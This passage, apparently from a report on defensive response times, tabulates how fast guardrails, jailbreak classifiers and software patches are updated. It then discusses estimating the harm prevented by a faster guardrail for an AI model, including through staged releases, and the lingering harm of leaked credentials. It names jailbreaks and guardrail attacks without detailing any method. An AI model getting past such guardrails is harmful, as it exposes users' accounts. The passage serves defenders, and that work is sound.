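| 16 to 24 hours, SESG | Confirming a threat, building a fix and testing it |
| 1 to 10 days, Anthropic's classifiers | Learning of a jailbreak to adjusting the classifier |
| About 12 hours, Imunify360's rules | First alert to release on all its servers |
| About 3 hours, Webglobe's PHP updates | Rolling out a finished fix to supported versions |
| 71 days, PHP2Shell | First report to public fix |
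| About 64 days, cPanel | First known attempt to public warning |

The reductions in harm are estimates. Ming and colleagues timed SESG's rounds and measured the guardrail's accuracy, but did not count successful attacks before and after Sangfor introduced the pipeline. OpenAI says its loop can "materially reduce real-world risk" but gives no incident counts. The figures of 135 and 42 attacks combine Sangfor's hours with an invented rate of attack attempts, so an operator should replace that rate with its own.

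Operators could measure the benefit during staged releases, because each one briefly leaves some users on the old control. In six hours at 50% coverage, the hypothetical assistant would see about six successful attacks among users on the old guardrail, and fewer than one among users on the new guardrail if it catches 95% of attempts. One release is too small a sample, but twenty would give about 125 successful attacks in the old group and 12 in the new. Operators would have to find these attacks afterwards, perhaps with a slower offline classifier. Attackers who switched to accounts on the old guardrail would make the new one look better than it is.

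A count of successful attacks also leaves out later harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, a fix does nothing about stolen passwords and access keys, which attackers often use weeks later. If the bank's assistant leaked account details before the guardrail caught the attack, the bank still has to search its logs for earlier successful attacks, warn the affected customers and replace whatever the attacker could reuse.
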